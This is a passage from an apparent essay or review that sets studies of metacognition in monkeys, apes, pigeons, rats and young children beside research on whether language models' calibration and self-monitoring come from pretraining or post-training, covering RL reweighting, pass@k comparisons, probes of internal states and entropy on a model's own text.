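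Brown then gave the successful monkeys a series of new tasks and analysed only the first session in which they could decline. The table gives the results and their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| New task, in order | Declined the hardest trials more than the easiest | More accurate on chosen than on forced tests |
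|---|---|---|
| Brightness of squares | Not significant (p = 0.13) | Not significant (p = 0.09) |
| Length of arcs | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant (p = 0.22) |
| Rotation of dot patterns | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Memory, with the test in view | Yes (p < 0.01) | Not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Memory, before seeing the test | Not significant (p = 0.06) | Not significant (p = 0.12) |

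Transfer was poor at first and improved with the number of tasks. On the brightness task, the monkeys declined 69% of the trials they could, and two of them declined every one, compared with 40% on the original task. Brown suggests that the monkeys may have needed practice, that the surprise of seeing the decline symbol in a new place may have worn off, or that the meaning of the response may have changed as they used it for more kinds of problem. If surprise was the obstacle, the monkeys had a general signal of uncertainty from the start and took time to show it, but if the response changed its meaning, varied training helped to build something more general.

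The design also allows an associative explanation. Before each first session, the monkeys had practised the new task for many sessions without the option to decline, earning food for correct answers. They could therefore have learned how often each level of difficulty earned food. A monkey that compared this with the guaranteed pellet would decline the hardest level immediately, as the behavioural economic model of Jozefowiez and colleagues predicts. The accuracy results are consistent with this. In the original task, the monkeys did no better on chosen than on forced tests of the same difficulty, and their overall accuracy rose only because they declined more of the hard ones. In the memory tasks, difficulty depended on delays of 0.2 to 48 seconds, which are public cues. With six or seven monkeys, however, Brown could easily have missed a small advantage on chosen tests.

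Hampton (2019), who had supervised the thesis, wrote that monkeys with metacognitive skill in one domain can generalise it to others "at least weakly", which fits these results. The results make it unlikely that the monkeys had learned only to avoid particular images, but they do not establish a single sense of uncertainty that works equally well in every domain.

### What failures can show

Capuchins readily learned a rewarded response to middling boxes but hardly ever declined them, which Smith and colleagues took as a sign of weak self-monitoring. Pigeons have also repeatedly failed tests of self-monitoring, even when declining earned them food. Sara Shettleworth and her colleagues, who ran those tests, concluded that pigeons either lack the capacity or have so much trouble expressing it that experimenters can hardly demonstrate it.

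The capuchins may instead have failed because they are less sensitive to risk than macaques, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers and a co-author had suggested. With only two possible answers, an animal that guesses is right half the time. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, report that Beran and co-workers later gave capuchins six answers to choose from, so that a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time. The capuchins then began to decline adaptively. Their earlier failure may therefore have reflected a willingness to risk wrong answers rather than an inability to monitor themselves. In their review, Subias and colleagues cite an experiment in which capuchins accurately expressed confidence, but they consider the evidence on the species mixed.

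Pigeons have shown no comparable success. They do not seek out missing information in a matching task where macaques do, but they will accept a smaller reward to learn early whether food is coming. Carruthers and Williams conclude that pigeons have something like curiosity, and that species may differ more in how they approach problems than in what they can do. A difference in approach is plausible for capuchins, which tend to try everything quickly, but it remains a suggestion for pigeons.

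Failure to decline is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no information about its own uncertainty. The animal may have the information but too little reason to act on it. The same caution applies to a base model that answers every question. But the capuchins' later success does not prove that they were monitoring themselves all along, because a higher risk also makes declining easier to learn by association.

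### Animals that nobody taught to decline

Brown's monkeys had to learn what the decline symbol did, and a third of them never used it well. The training may have created self-monitoring, or it may only have given the monkeys a way to show it. Experiments that use natural behaviour are the best way to find out which.

In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children saw which tube it went into on only some trials, and they could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. They looked more often when they had not seen the food go in, and rhesus monkeys did the same in a later study. None of them had to learn an artificial response, because they already look for food.

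Several findings count against the idea that apes look out of a general habit of searching until food comes into view. Some chose the correct tube after seeing only that another was empty. Apes that could use sound looked less if the experimenter shook the tube and the food rattled. According to Subias and colleagues, apes also cut down on unnecessary looking when looking took more effort, but kept looking when they had not seen where the food was.

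Response competition is harder to rule out. The idea is that an ape that has seen food go into a tube has a strong urge to reach for that tube, while one that hasn't is free to look around. If this is the whole explanation, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce unnecessary looking. But Call found that apes that already knew where the food was checked more often when it was more attractive. He compared this to a traveller who keeps checking for a passport because looking is easy and losing it would cause serious trouble. Subias and colleagues warn, however, that apes may simply enjoy looking at attractive food.

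Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos went further in removing training by giving each of their free-ranging rhesus monkeys a single trial, so none could learn from earlier trials when looking helped. The monkeys still tended to look when they did not know where the food was.

*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) instead tested the same animals repeatedly, in a free-ranging group of about 450 on the Japanese island of Awaji. About 30 monkeys started training and ten completed the experiment. On obvious trials, the experimenter put a finger into only one of four tubes. On ambiguous trials, she passed the food between her hands and put fingers into all four. The monkeys looked before choosing on 82% of ambiguous trials and 44% of obvious ones. When they didn't look, they found the food on 99% of obvious trials and 25% of ambiguous ones, the rate expected from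 guessing.

To test the associative explanation, Subias and colleagues lowered the apparatus so that looking took more effort. They reasoned that if a monkey had merely learned to look in response to certain hand movements, extra effort should either have no effect or reduce looking equally on obvious trials, where the monkey did not need to look, and ambiguous ones. Five monkeys reduced their looking mainly on obvious trials, and the reduction was statistically significant for three of them. For the group as a whole, however, looking fell on both kinds of trial, from 56% to 29% on obvious trials and from 92% to 73% on ambiguous ones. Better food had no consistent effect on looking, which matches neither the drop that response competition predicts nor Call's result with apes.

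These animals had some relevant training. They had learned to watch the experimenter and remember where the food went, and seven of them had seen a few ambiguous trials in an earlier study. The different hand movements could also have served as a cue. Even so, Subias and colleagues have good reason to conclude that macaques don't need extensive laboratory training to look for information they lack, and the single trials of Rosati and Santos support this conclusion.

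That does not establish that they monitor themselves, because each method has a different weakness. An animal trained to respond to a symbol can do so before the test, when no answer competes with that response, but it has a long history of rewards. Untrained responses such as looking largely avoid this problem, but they compete directly with reaching. The two kinds of experiment support each other only if both measure the same ability, and nobody has shown that they do.

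### Children who decline before they can explain

Studies of children offer another way to separate self-monitoring from training, because children can act on uncertainty before they can talk about it. Psychologists long thought that children could not monitor their own knowledge until late in the preschool years. In verbal tests, three-year-olds do not reliably report what they do and don't know.

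Tasks designed for animals gave different results. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) asked children of about four and a half to deliver birthday presents to two cartoon mice. The presents came in 20 shades from blue to pink, and one mouse was to get the blue ones and the other the pink ones. A child who was unsure could pass a present to a helper, who sent it to the right mouse. The 17 children whose results they analysed asked for help most often with shades near the middle, where they also made the most errors (the correlation between accuracy and requests for help was −0.49).

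The children received a sticker after every five presents, whether their answers were right or wrong, so the stickers did not reward asking for help. The task still has weaknesses, because a child could see that a present was purplish, happy and sad faces gave feedback after each answer, and the helper always got the present to the right place. The children also asked for help across about the middle third of the range, less precisely than adults or monkeys usually do.

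Much younger children can ask for help too. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment by Louise Goupil and co-workers in which 20-month-olds turned to an adult when a choice was too difficult. In another experiment, infants of 12 and 18 months saw a toy disappear into one of two boxes and, after a delay, pointed to the box where they thought it was. The experimenters had put the toy out of reach in a hidden pocket so they could measure how long each infant kept searching. Search time depended on both the delay and whether the infant had pointed to the right box.

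Proust takes this as evidence that infants were confident or unsure about their choice. She argues that if only the strength of the memory controlled how they searched, only the delay should have affected how they searched. But memories of the same age can differ in strength, and an infant with a strong memory of the toy would point correctly and search for longer without judging the memory.

A 2013 study of children aged three and a half, by Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian, shows the clearest contrast between action and words. The children learned which object went with which animal, then tried to pick the right object from four and rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their stated confidence was no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they had not, but they looked longer at the confident faces after correct answers.

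Psychologists call the ability to use such a signal procedural metacognition. Declarative metacognition, the ability to describe what one knows or doubts, also needs concepts such as knowing and forgetting, and it develops later. The boundary is not completely sharp, though. Beran and colleagues cite evidence that some children can say at two and a half whether they know what a word means.

Teaching may help connect children's decisions to skip trials with their reports of confidence. Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti found in 2013 that the two followed the same pattern in three- to five-year-olds. Proust notes that they had first taught the children which words to use for their feelings of uncertainty. If Proust is right, the lesson gave the children words for a signal they already had, as later training does for language models on the elicitation view. When other researchers left out the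 lesson, three-year-olds still skipped trials sensibly. How well they did this was unrelated to how well they understood other people's false beliefs on tests, so skipping does not seem to require a developed theory of mind.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys decide flexibly, and they do not attribute declining a trial to simple association, but they deny that it involves metacognition. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult choice imagines what each response will lead to. Either answer seems likely to end in a boring time-out, while the uncertainty response leads straight to the next trial, so the monkey prefers it. The monkey has assessed a risk in the world and need not represent anything about its own mind. Similarly, an animal that looks into a tube may be asking where the food is without thinking that it does not know.

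Carruthers and Williams extend the argument to memory. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to pass the test and takes it, while one that has forgotten does not expect to pass and declines. They conclude that the monkey needs the memory to succeed but does not need to monitor it. In their view, having a memory simply amounts to behaving differently than one would without it.

Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment on people that they both worked on. Toby Nicholson and co-workers gave adults a version of the monkeys' task and a test in which they stated their confidence in words. If both relied on the same ability, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic adults did as well as others on the monkeys' task but worse on the confidence test, and performance on that test correlated with the ability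 to infer other people's mental states. Carruthers and Williams concede that the two tasks might draw on separate forms of metacognition, but see little reason to think so. The result weakens a common argument that monkeys must be monitoring themselves because people who do the same task report monitoring themselves.

Proust does believe in separate forms of metacognition. She agrees that animals do not represent their mental states as mental states, but argues that they can evaluate their own thinking through feelings. Such a feeling might depend on how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives come to mind, which are cues about how the processing is going rather than what it is about. She also rejects the idea that genuine metacognition must be free of reinforcement, because an animal can learn from experience how well its feelings of confidence predict success, and so calibrate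 them. On this account, reward and self-monitoring are compatible explanations, since reward can train the use of an internal signal.

Proust's main evidence comes from rats that had to identify the stronger of two smells in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward. A rat could give up waiting and start again. Rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly on the same mixture, and they were more willing to wait after correct choices. About a fifth of the neurons recorded in one region of the frontal cortex predicted whether a choice was right. Proust concludes that the rats could not have relied on a learned value for each mixture.

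That conclusion holds for the mixture itself, but the same mixture may not smell the same to the rat each time. In the model by Jozefowiez and colleagues, an animal learns how much reward to expect after each impression, so a rat could have learned that a faint or ambiguous impression seldom leads to food. Proust also cites an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens that they would lose if they made an error, but could cash in before answering. They cashed in when a trial was difficult, especially when they had more to lose. Proust infers that they combined their uncertainty with the value of the tokens, but Carruthers and Williams could describe the same behaviour as an assessment of risk.

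Perner asked how behaviour could distinguish being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain, and that question applies to all these experiments. In their review, Subias and colleagues suggest looking at the brain. Monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can keep a memory yet behave as if they lacked it when they must judge whether they remember. Healthy monkeys, like people, can also misjudge what they know. Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that the monkeys' confidence depended partly on how visually striking the stimuli were, which can cause such errors.

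These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that a monkey takes or declines a memory test simply because it has or lacks the memory. If damage can impair the judgement but spare the memory, the judgement must depend on some further process. That process would be self-monitoring if it uses information about the memory to guide a choice. The monkey would not have to know that it is remembering, so Perner's question would remain open.

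## The view that post-training exposes what pretraining learned

Apes and toddlers look for missing information or ask for help without being trained to. On the elicitation view, base models similarly already have information about their likely errors, and post-training only gets them to express it in their replies.

For post-training to expose what pretraining learned, it must be able to make a rare reply common without building a new ability. The base model must also have some signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot. The mathematics of RL supports the first condition but does not settle the second.

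### How reward amplifies a rare reply

Li and Liu derive the exponential reweighting of a base model's answers from the quantity that RL with a drift penalty maximises:

E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer with reward R, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained distribution q has moved from the base model's distribution, p₀. The best possible q is

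q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose a base model replies "I don't know" to a certain question 1% of the time and otherwise gives wrong answers. If the reward for declining to answer is 0.5 higher than for a wrong answer, and β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds of declining rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, so the chance of declining rises from 1% to about 60%.

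The result depends strongly on β. The model would decline only 11% of the time with β at 0.2, but more than 99% of the time with β at 0.05. Lowering β only lets the reward outweigh the base model's initial preference for another answer, but Li and Liu point out that a change like this can look like the sudden arrival of an ability.

### What lies within a base model's reach

Whether such a change counts as elicitation depends on the model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice on a finite budget. Some of these behaviours appear reliably in ordinary use. Others are in what Li and Liu call the tail, meaning that they rarely appear in a single attempt but do appear over many attempts. The response "I don't know", which has a 1% chance, is in the tail, and reward can amplify it as the formula describes.

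A behaviour can also be hard to reach because it requires a series of unlikely steps. A model might have to draft an answer, check it by a second method, notice a conflict and only then decline. If the base model almost never completes the whole series, RL has few successes to reinforce. Training may still produce the behaviour with search that preserves promising partial attempts, rewards for intermediate steps or outside tools. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create an ability in this way, but they credit these additions rather than reward alone.

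They apply the same reasoning to SFT. SFT only trains the model to fit example answers, so its effect depends on where the examples came from. Examples written by a stronger model can contain behaviour that the base model would practically never produce.

Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique measure and depends on the budget. For example, a reply with a one in 10,000 chance will probably not appear in 100 samples but almost certainly will in 100,000. The line between eliciting an ability and creating it is therefore partly a choice, and a claim that training elicited an ability means little without the number of attempts the base model needed.

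### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have also argued over whether RL creates an ability or exposes one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on problems whose answers a program can check. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

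The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, RL training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

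Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from about 26% to 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will probably solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

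With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 on fewer than 5% of attempts, but it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The RL-trained model did so for 23 of its own 25 hardest problems. The researchers also made the trained model's output more random, to match the variety of the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

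By contrast, a model trained with SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Li and Liu would expect this when examples bring in outside information.

The reweighting formula predicts that RL should make every problem with some chance of success easier, because a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. A possible explanation for why RL loses some problems is that real training samples only a few attempts at each one, while updates from other problems change the same network. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts in their own runs, and a solution with a 1% chance is missing from all eight about 92% of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 helped a little, as this explanation suggests. But adding a small penalty for drift, which might have protected rare solutions, left the model solving far fewer problems within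 128 attempts.

A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues, in contrast, that RL can extend reasoning beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. A model that has mastered easier problems makes different attempts at harder ones, so a curriculum could help it solve problems that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues called for better exploration and left open whether RL on a larger scale would surpass the base model. The language models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and their results describe the RL of early 2025 and do not establish a permanent limit.

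### Why self-monitoring needs a different test

Checking whether a base model succeeds at least once in many attempts works in mathematics because a program can identify the correct answer, but it doesn't work for "I don't know". A model that gives this reply 1% of the time will probably produce it within 256 attempts at any question, including questions it can answer easily, so the method can't tell us whether the model declines specifically on questions it can't answer.

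The formula has the same weakness. In the table, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and β is 0.1. The base model declines 1% of the time on each of the three questions.

| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Ideal chance of a correct answer after RL | Ideal chance of a wrong answer after RL | Ideal chance of "I don't know" after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
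| 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 0% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4% | 6% |

After ideal training, the model often declines the question it cannot answer and almost never declines the one it can, so it seems to know which questions it can answer. But before training it declined both equally often, so the difference must come from the reward rather than from its earlier tendency to decline. The formula uses the true reward for each question, and whoever set those rewards knew the correct answers.

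The last row shows this more clearly. The base model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering correctly, and now it does so nine times out of ten. Insight into its own knowledge could not produce this improvement. A network can approach this ideal on its training questions by memorising which reply earned the reward. On a new question it receives no reward, so it has to rely on a signal it can detect itself. Only new questions can therefore show whether it has such a signal.

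Suppose instead that the reward favours declining by the same amount on every question, without using an answer key. If the base model already declines 1% of the time on questions it can answer and 5% on questions it cannot, a 148-fold increase in the odds raises those rates to 60% and 89%. The model now declines too much, but it still declines more often on the questions it cannot answer. If both rates start at 1%, both end at 60%. The elicitation view requires a difference of this kind to exist before post-training begins, in the model's replies, its probabilities or its internal states.

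### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported early evidence of such a difference in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model gave each letter closely matched how often options with that probability were correct. Larger models were better calibrated, and including a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

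The results depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely. They point out that ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to weigh concrete options against each other. Rejecting all the options, which the base models did poorly, is closer to saying "I don't know".

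When a language model was shown one of its own answers and asked whether it was true, its probability of "True" usually stayed close to 50% if the prompt contained no examples. Adding twenty examples improved its judgments considerably, and most of the gain was in calibration rather than discrimination. Because examples in a prompt don't change the network's weights, the information that separated right answers from wrong ones must already have been there. The examples mainly helped the model express that information as correctly scaled probabilities, which is a small case of elicitation without post-training.

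Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. This result is weaker evidence about what the base model contained, because the training adjusted the whole network.

In a short experiment, models trained with RL from human feedback at first looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the log-probabilities by that number, largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, it turns a probability of 99% into 86%. The adjustment lowers the models' confidence in every answer but keeps the answers ranked in the same order. RL had exaggerated the models' confidence but had apparently left much of the information behind it intact.

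The reweighting formula helps to explain why. Suppose a base model gives its preferred option 70% on a large group of two-option questions, and is right 70% of the time. If it cannot tell these questions apart, its preferred option gets an average reward of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. With β at 0.1, ideal training raises the preferred option's probability to 99%. In a second group, where the model starts at 60% and is right 60% of the time, the same training raises it to 92%. The model is now badly overconfident in both groups, but it is still more confident in the first. Dividing the log-odds by about 5.8 almost exactly restores both original probabilities. The example is simplified, because human feedback rewards more than correctness, but it shows how RL could ruin calibration without harming discrimination.

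OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar contrast. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. The model is unlikely to have lost knowledge, because both versions scored about the same on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. But the published plots cover only calibration, so they don't show whether the post-trained model could still separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

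### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Choosing a letter is a special case because one token holds the whole answer. In open-ended questions, different strings can have the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so training a model to predict the next token does not obviously make its confidence in a meaning accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that this training usually does make that confidence accurate.

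Researchers at Apple sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

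Good calibration is more informative here than it was for the imaginary model that always stated 70%, because confidence in these tests varied from question to question. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time and answers given with 40% confidence are right 40% of the time, confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

To explain the result, Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is not calibrated. Suppose it gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict the text better by shifting some probability to the other answers whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its prediction loss. The adjustments have the same exponential form as the reweighting in RL. They then assume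 that a pretrained model has no such easy improvements left.

An adjustment is easy only if the model can detect when it is needed. To lower the probability of every answer that means Paris, the model has to adjust its first word, before it has settled on any phrasing, so it already needs an estimate of its own confidence. The theory therefore predicts good calibration where a model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the correct answer.

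Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models. Given a mathematics question, the add-on had to predict what answers the model would give. Where it succeeded, the model was usually well calibrated. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, since a model cannot normally predict the result of a long calculation in advance. They were underconfident, as their most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

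Another comparison tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. The researchers describe the general pattern as damage from RL, but this comparison stopped at DPO.

This work offers a reason why pretraining would form a signal of confidence, which the elicitation view otherwise lacks. The explanation is still partly conjecture, since only the link between calibration and prediction loss is fully proved. It also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Where popular misconceptions dominate the text, a model can predict that text well and be confidently wrong.

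### Reading correctness from internal states

Researchers have also looked for the signal inside the network, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained here to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations after the model had processed a question but before it wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

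*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a similar probe to programming. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

A probe can support the elicitation view only if it works on a base model, because a signal in a finished assistant could have arisen at any stage of training. The evidence from base models is thinner. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as a base variant. On mathematics problems, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for question length. For single answers, the linear probe reached 0.68 and a more flexible probe reached 0.75, compared with 0.73 for question length. So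 this base model's activations contained a strong signal of whether the majority answer would be right, but they predicted the correctness of single answers little or no better than question length did.

The same paper offers some support for the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B think for longer, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A simple probe can read less from the model's state at the start when the result depends more on reasoning still to come. Some of the signal may only have changed form, since a more flexible probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76.

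Some of this information appears once the model has started reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, using activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. The figure is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) directly compares base and post-trained models. In both, true and false statements differ along a direction in the space of activations. This direction was highly similar before and after post-training, and researchers could take it from one model and use it to intervene in the other. The direction associated with refusing requests changed much more. This is roughly the pattern the elicitation view predicts, in which post-training changes a model's behaviour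 but leaves the underlying information stable. However, recognising that a statement is true is different from knowing whether one can answer a question, and a model may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

### Whether the model uses the signal

The main objection to all this evidence is that a signal can describe a model without the model using it. A loaded die that lands on six half the time has an accurate probability of one half for that result, but it does not monitor anything. When Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers and count them, they calculate the confidence themselves, and the model produces each answer without seeing the other 49. A probe has the same problem, because researchers train it with an answer key, and it may combine activations in a way that no later part of the network does.

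The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues partly answers the objection. If a base model stays calibrated by adjusting its first word to its own confidence, then that confidence does influence what it writes. However, they showed only that this adjustment is possible and easy to learn, and did not identify it inside a network. A model could also give calibrated answers by weighing the evidence for Paris against the evidence for Rome, which would be uncertainty about geography rather than self-monitoring.

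Experiments that intervene in a network offer better evidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered a multiple-choice question. The paper concludes that the model's internal confidence drives its decision to abstain, so at least one model uses such a signal.

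But the signal was a poor guide to correctness. Activations at that point separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the model's adjusted token probabilities did little better, at 0.62. Once the researchers accounted for the model's confidence, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance. Like the macaque that declined boxes near his own misplaced boundary between sparse and dense, Gemma relied on how close the decision seemed, which was often a bad measure of whether it was right.

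*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's activations after it had answered predicted whether it would later stand by the answer or abstain (AUROC about 0.94) much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.66). When probes are applied after an answer, much of what looks like self-evaluation may therefore be the model's commitment to that answer.

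*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports more favourable results. Activations just after an answer contained more information about its accuracy than the model's stated confidence did, and they predicted which errors the model could correct. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it reported as errors, but only 27% of the wrong answers it endorsed. Its evaluation was thus closely tied to whether it changed the answer, although this correlation cannot prove that the evaluation caused the change.

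If a model has a signal that it does not express, a little training should be enough to connect the signal to words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Gemma 3 4B. The researcher sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. The version planned in advance failed, but after the researcher removed a filter on the training data, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on new questions. The paper cautions that this does not show a change in the model's underlying metacognitive capacity, which is consistent with the elicitation view. But counting correct answers requires an answer key, so the training gave the model information beyond how consistent its own answers were. The model could have used that information to learn which kinds of question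 it tends to get wrong.

Interventions on a finished assistant cannot show when it began to use its confidence. For base models, the closest evidence is the self-evaluation experiment of Kadavath and colleagues, in which a base model's judgements of its own answers depended on whether the answers were correct. These judgements fit the definition of self-monitoring only loosely. A language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the truth of an answer is a fact about the world. The base model may therefore have assessed its own answers as it would anyone else's. The base version of OLMo failed completely at detecting an injected concept, a task that does require access to the model's own internal state.

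## The view that post-training builds self-monitoring

OLMo could detect injected concepts only after post-training, as expected if post-training creates self-monitoring. Defenders of this view must still explain why post-training would build a new process when pretraining did not. They also need evidence that post-training did more than connect an existing signal to what the model says.

### An incentive that pretraining lacks

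During pretraining, a model predicts text that other people wrote, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. When an assistant answers a user, every token it writes becomes part of its own input. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that an assistant can therefore gain from recognising its own output. For example, it could settle on a plan for its answer and then choose its words more predictably, so that the randomness in sampling each token does less harm. The paper describes this change as a move from simulation, in which the model predicts any writer from the outside, to enaction, in which the assistant's words are its own actions.

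To look for such recognition, they measured the entropy of a model's predictions:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When Llama 3.1 70B processed its own chat answers, the median entropy was 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), roughly the entropy of putting 99.7% of the probability on one token. On web text the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. G. and Lindsey report that, across model families, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

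Web pages and chat answers differ in more than who wrote them, so for a fairer comparison G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 70B did not have lower entropy on its post-trained version's answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

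They also tracked the effect through the training of Olmo 3 32B. The base model had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After SFT, its entropy was lower on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the reduction to text in the user's turn and text without a chat format, and RL widened the gap in all three settings.

This order is a problem for the argument from incentives, because the effect appeared before RL began, and SFT and DPO both use fixed answers, so neither feeds the model's own output back to it. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turns because it trains only on those turns. On this account, the model's own answers then contain few tokens to which it assigned low probability, which makes its next predictions more confident still.

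They tested the last step by adding a single token, likely or unlikely, to a fixed text and measuring the change in entropy. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

S is the surprise of the added token, or −log p. H is the average surprise the model should expect, so the first term is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The slope a was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero for both on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even when a token was as surprising as expected. The base model therefore already responded to its own surprise, and post-training added a steady tendency to become more certain in the assistant's role.

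Calling the result self-recognition overstates it. A model's own text consists largely of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so any model that becomes more confident after correct predictions will tend to have lower entropy on that text, even without information about who wrote it.

### Telling inserted words from its own

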